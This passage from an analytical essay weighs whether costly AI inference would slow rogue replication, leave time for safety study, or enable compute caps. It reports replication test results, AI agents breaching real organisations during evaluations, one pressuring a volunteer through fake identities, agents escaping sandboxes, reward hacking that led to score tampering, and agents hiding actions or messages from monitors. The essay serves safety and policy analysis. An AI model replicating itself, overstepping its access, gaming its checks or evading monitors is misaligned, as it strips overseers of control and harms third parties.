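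The strength of the barrier depends on why the model needs so much compute. A model with a huge number of parameters is hard to move and needs many linked chips. A model that needs the compute because it reasons for a long time may have fewer parameters than an equally capable model that answers quickly. It could then be easier to copy out of a data centre and might fit on one server, though it would get little done there.

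Suppose the eight-chip server writes 1,000 tokens a second, or 86.4 million a day. If a day's human work takes 8 million tokens, the high estimate for GPT-5, the server does the work of about 11 people at about $1,350 a month each. If the model needs ten times as many tokens, the server does the work of about one person and costs more than $13,000 a month. If each worker earns $6,000 a month, the population of copies would grow rapidly in the first case and die out in the second. These numbers are invented too, but a tenfold difference in tokens per task is well within the range of current models.

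An expensive AI could avoid part of this cost by copying a smaller model instead of itself. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Claude and GPT models couldn't be given access to their own parameters, so they were told to install an open Qwen model. An escaped mildly superintelligent system could do the same, planning from one server while smaller models did routine work elsewhere. This population would be less capable than the one Karnofsky describes, but much cheaper to run.

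An agent could spread without any model of its own by paying a company for access to a commercial model and copying only its instructions and memory to each new machine. It would need hardly any hardware, but the company could close the agent's accounts as soon as it noticed them, so d in the formula would be high.

### Can current models copy themselves?

Air and colleagues credit METR with introducing "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024, meaning autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Most tests since then have measured parts of the process separately.

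The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and computing power, but worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

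A 60% success rate on separate tasks means a lower success rate when an AI has to do them all in a row. If an escape had four stages and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failure might alert somebody. UK AISI thought the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence that any of them had tried to replicate spontaneously.

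The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reached a similar conclusion. Models couldn't reliably complete some key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and parameters. But Bengio and colleagues saw a large gap between such demonstrations and an AI that could keep running while people tried to shut it down.

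Three months later, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade reported what they believe was the first test of the whole process. They told an agent to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The success rates leave out runs where the agent refused.

| Model doing the copying | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
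| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The open model with 27 billion parameters also succeeded 33% of the time, and it was copying itself. In a separate run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the run.

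The test was easy in several ways that matter for the dry-tinder scenario. The researchers had planted a weakness in each target, given it no defences and told the agent which machine to attack. The targets in the international run already had suitable chips. O'Reilly told reporters that such test environments were "like soft jelly" and that the result might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

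Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of such targets, which makes suitable hardware free in the growth formula. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours in the simulation, a figure the researchers call an upper limit. A real escaped AI would have to find machines that were vulnerable and powerful enough, and a larger model would find fewer of them.

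Two broader reviews are cautious about these results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats work on replication as early evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed have conflicting results.

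That rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, before the jump that Palisade measured. Uuk and colleagues also point out that fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to get responsibly. For example, it would be unsafe to test how well an AI can spread across the internet by letting it try.

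AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules, even as models have done better at it in tests. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

Anthropic nevertheless warned about small models in October 2026. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading across gadgets such as smart TVs and ovens. In Anthropic's experiments, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate but struggled to complete the entire process (Reuters, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, 2026).

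A smart oven couldn't hold anything like today's largest models, so the warning is little evidence of whether a mildly superintelligent system could spread this way when it first appears. But the amount of hardware needed for a given ability can fall quickly. Palisade tested two successive Qwen models, each with 35 billion parameters and running on a single A100. The older model produced no working copies in 25 attempts, while the newer one succeeded in 4 of 31, though these samples are small.

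## Would high running costs make such systems safer to study?

If the first mildly superintelligent systems cost too much to run in large numbers, there may be a period when they have little effect on the wider world. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord suggests this as a possible benefit of inference scaling. If human-level systems cost more than human workers, researchers could study them and show them to world leaders before they transform society. Ord mentions the idea only briefly and doesn't estimate how long the period would last.

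Steve Newman also expects much of the critical safety work to happen while AI is only modestly better than people. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, he says this is when people will learn to use general-purpose AI for safety research and practise their safety techniques on systems where the results matter. He also expects "wake-up calls", meaning incidents serious enough to make people act but, with luck, not too serious to recover from. He thinks this stage will last years, if not decades, because AI research needs hardware and experiments as well as intelligence. High running costs would be another reason to expect a long stage.

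Newman also says that people must learn to manage systems smarter than themselves by the start of this stage. That is hard to reconcile with doing so much of the safety work after it starts, unless people can survive their early mistakes. Survival might be more likely if high running costs keep the number of copies small.

### How long would the period last?

Suppose a system at first costs R times as much as the people who could do the same work, and its price falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs R ÷ f^t times as much as they do. It therefore costs the same as people after

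t = ln R ÷ ln f years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Initial cost compared with people | Price falls 5-fold a year | Price falls 10-fold a year | Price falls 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |

The fivefold and tenfold rates are Epoch AI's rough estimates for a fixed level of capability. The fiftyfold rate allows for AI speeding up the work of making AI cheaper. Even a very high initial cost doesn't provide much time, because at the tenfold rate, a system that starts out ten times as expensive takes only one more year to match human wages.

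The period could be shorter than the table suggests because a developer can first use the system to make AI cheaper to run. If the price falls tenfold in the first year and fiftyfold a year after that, a system that starts at 100 times the human cost reaches parity after 1.6 years instead of 2.

Some customers will also use the AI before its cost falls to human wages. If the AI initially costs R times human wages and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, a task worth V times the usual human rate becomes profitable after ln(R ÷ V) ÷ ln f years. With R at 100 and f at 10, a task worth ten times the usual rate becomes profitable after one year, and a task worth a hundred times the usual rate is profitable immediately. Military planning and AI research could easily be among these high-value tasks, so the most worrying uses might leave the least time for study.

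There may also be no such period. The formula gives a positive answer only if the system starts out more expensive than people, but one recent estimate put the cost of AI agents at about 3% of the human cost on tasks the agents complete half the time. Ord's hope depends on the first mildly superintelligent systems being very different from these agents.

### Is a long chain of simple steps easier to supervise?

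Lukas Finnveden has a separate reason for optimism. An AI might do expert work by taking an enormous number of steps, none of which would be beyond an ordinary person. He expects such an AI to be easier to supervise than one that does the same amount of useful work in a few brilliant steps, because someone checking its steps would rarely find a leap of reasoning that a person couldn't have made.

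Finnveden accepts that developers would still have to deal with smarter systems eventually. He thinks the easier ones could help them prepare by doing safety research or giving people more time.

He also describes how the advantage could disappear. If developers train a group of AIs only on the group's final results, the AIs might learn to communicate in strings of numbers people can't read, or to hide messages in ordinary English. High running costs offer some protection, because developers can't afford to train a large, expensive group this way for long. Developers could also reward an AI for suggestions that seem good after careful thought, without trying them out. That would be a serious handicap in jobs such as programming, where someone would have to judge a program without running it.

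After OpenAI announced o3, Finnveden conceded that its training might have relied so heavily on final results that some of these hopes no longer held. He also noted that one long chain of reasoning is a little harder to supervise than many short ones, because a person checking a step in the middle may need to know what came before it.

The argument also depends on why the system is expensive. If it is expensive because it writes out a long chain of reasoning, people have more of its thinking to read. The expense doesn't help a supervisor when it comes from a huge number of parameters, because nobody can directly read the extra computation behind each token.

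### Can testing cause the harm it is meant to prevent?

The case for a study period assumes that people can study these systems safely. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, and developers and evaluators soon found other tests that had gone wrong.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found breaches in six. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, 15 outside computers ran malicious software that a model had published. Anthropic had made contact with two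 of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

*Incident Report* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar problem in a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

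These figures are a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary use. The testers had switched off safeguards that protect the public to find out what the models could do without them. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access, and a mistake in the instructions made some of the tasks look impossible within the rules. But researchers would probably want to test a mildly superintelligent system without its safeguards too, for the same reason.

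High running costs wouldn't have prevented the breaches that Anthropic reported, because a single copy carried out each one. The damage was very far from a defeat of humanity, but a more capable copy might do more with the same access, including setting itself up on someone else's hardware.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is deeply unsafe. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he warns that developers would be under enormous pressure to use a system that had taken so much money and effort to build, and that other people would be tempted to steal or leak it. This is an objection to relying on a study period, which begins only once the system exists.

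### How long did companies pause?

A study period also helps only if developers use it to study the systems. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long developers are willing to stop when something goes wrong.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, with better monitoring and stricter rules for outside testers.

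OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, says that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was moving its work to more secure computing systems and prioritized safety research.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

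The repairs may not have covered everything. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked this.

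Companies are therefore willing to interrupt valuable work for days or weeks after an accident. This gives some support to Ord's hope, but these interruptions are much shorter than the two years in the middle of the table. Companies also spent much of the time securing computers, which is necessary but doesn't explain why the models behaved as they did. And a company can't learn from its tests while they are stopped.

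### What did researchers learn from the incidents?

In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation that shows what a few weeks of study can achieve. After finding a fourth breach, from January, in a set of transcripts its first search had missed, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then read. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

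People couldn't have read so many transcripts, so this is an example of AI helping with safety research, as Newman expects. But the search that missed the fourth breach also relied on an AI agent, which is a reason to be careful with such help.

The investigation changed Anthropic's explanation of the attacks. In July, the company had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. To check this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and changed the evidence it could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence to other copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

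Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. This is a problem for Finnveden's argument because Mythos 5 had written its reasoning in plain English, yet that reasoning misled Anthropic's own staff. It also misled a new automated monitor that researchers tried on the transcript, and the monitor concluded that nothing real was at risk. However, monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught this behaviour. Readable steps are therefore not enough, and a supervisor also has to check what the AI is doing.

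The researchers then built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The improvement may not carry over to real situations, since the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic also tested one possible cause of such behaviour. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks where it could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. It hadn't behaved nearly so badly before this training. This gives developers something specific to fix, although the researchers don't think cheating is the only cause, and they couldn't find a single root cause for what Mythos 5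 had done.

So a few weeks of work produced a better explanation, a way to reproduce the problem and a partial remedy. But Anthropic's checks before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious. The company discovered the problem only because a rival's accident prompted it to look. Researchers with a mildly superintelligent system might likewise learn what to look for only after the system had done some harm.

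### Is an expensive system harder to study?

These investigations relied on models that were cheap enough to run many thousands of times. A system that costs 100 times as much as people would be much harder to test.

Breaches occurred in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic first reviewed. At that rate, researchers would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. Suppose each run does ten hours of work that an engineer would otherwise do for $120 an hour.

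At 3% of the human cost: 70,000 × 10 × $3.60 ≈ $2.5 million

At 100 times the human cost: 70,000 × 10 × $12,000 = $8.4 billion.

This is only an illustration, because the rate depends heavily on the test. Researchers can also look for problems more efficiently by designing tests likely to provoke them. Even so, the high price that keeps the public from using a system would also keep researchers from testing it thoroughly.

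Supervising the copies that do run should be easier. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. If this ratio stays the same, monitoring a given set of chips takes about the same amount of compute whether they run a million copies that each need little compute or a thousand that each need much more. But with only a thousand copies, people could also follow what each one was working on.

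### Would extra time make people safer?

Time to study a system helps only if the research makes it less dangerous. In a mathematical model, the economist Li Gan (2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*) separates the danger of using a powerful AI, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a more powerful one. Delaying that move increases the first danger, because people spend more months exposed to the existing AI. The delay makes them safer overall only if they learn enough in the meantime.

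In Gan's main example, safety research has to make the most advanced AI about 57 times less dangerous to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month. If a developer spent all its compute on safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months and the work would take about 17 months, which fits within a two-year study period. If the research were half as productive, the work would take about 34 months, so two years would be too short. It would take longer still if the developer kept using most of its compute for customers and new models, as developers normally do.

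Gan based these figures on the judgements of a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The example also makes the danger depend on how capable the AI is and leaves out how many copies are running. If Karnofsky is right that the number of copies matters most, a small population of expensive copies would be less dangerous each month than Gan assumes, and waiting would be a better choice.

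### Could governments limit running compute instead?

High running costs don't last, but a government could limit how much compute an AI system may use. In a Forethought essay, Ord explains why a limit on training alone might not work. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much compute for each task.

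Aguirre proposes that no AI model use more than 10^27 FLOP in training, about twice what Grok 4 used, and that no AI system run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. The second limit applies to each system of connected models, so a company could run several systems at once. Aguirre would enforce the limits through security features built into AI chips. A chip could, for example, need regular permission to keep working, or block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list.

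The number of copies that could run under the second limit depends on how much compute each one needs.

| Assumption about one copy | FLOP/s per copy | Copies at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate for transformative AI | 10^16 | 10,000 |
| Cotra's estimate for the human brain | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| Karnofsky's figure | 10^14 | 1 million |
| GPT-5 at human thinking speed, high cost per token | 5 × 10^12 | 20 million |
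| GPT-5 at human thinking speed, low cost per token | 8 × 10^11 | 120 million |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and count its tokens as equal to tokens of human thought, so they probably overstate how much work the copies could do. With Epoch AI's median estimate of the tokens needed for a day's work, the limit would allow about 6 million workers.

This spread makes it very hard to choose a safe compute limit. Suppose a government wants to allow no more than 100,000 copies at human speed. If each copy needs as much compute as Cotra's estimate for the brain, the right limit is 10^20 FLOP/s. If each copy needs as little as GPT-5 might, that limit would allow 1,200 times too many. To be sure of allowing no more than 100,000, the government would have to set the limit at about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is roughly what 80 H100s can do and too little to run any large commercial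 chatbot.

Nobody will know the right figure until someone has built a mildly superintelligent system and measured what it costs to run. A government could start with a low limit and raise it later, which is safer than starting high but would be expensive if the low limit proved unnecessary. Aguirre would let an international agency raise or lower the limit.

The agency would probably have to keep lowering the compute limit. If developers need a third as much compute each year for the same work, a limit that allows 100,000 copies today will allow 2.7 million in three years. Aguirre recognises this problem and says compute limits might eventually become irrelevant.

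Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one system. In AISI's tests, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. If several systems can cooperate like this, each could stay within the limit while the group far exceeded it.

A limit on compute also can't prevent harm that takes only a few copies. Aguirre calls such a limit a blunt tool and says that unless it is very low, it probably wouldn't stop someone from building a system powerful enough to cause serious disruption. He would therefore also require developers to get government approval before training any AI that is highly capable, general and able to act on its own.
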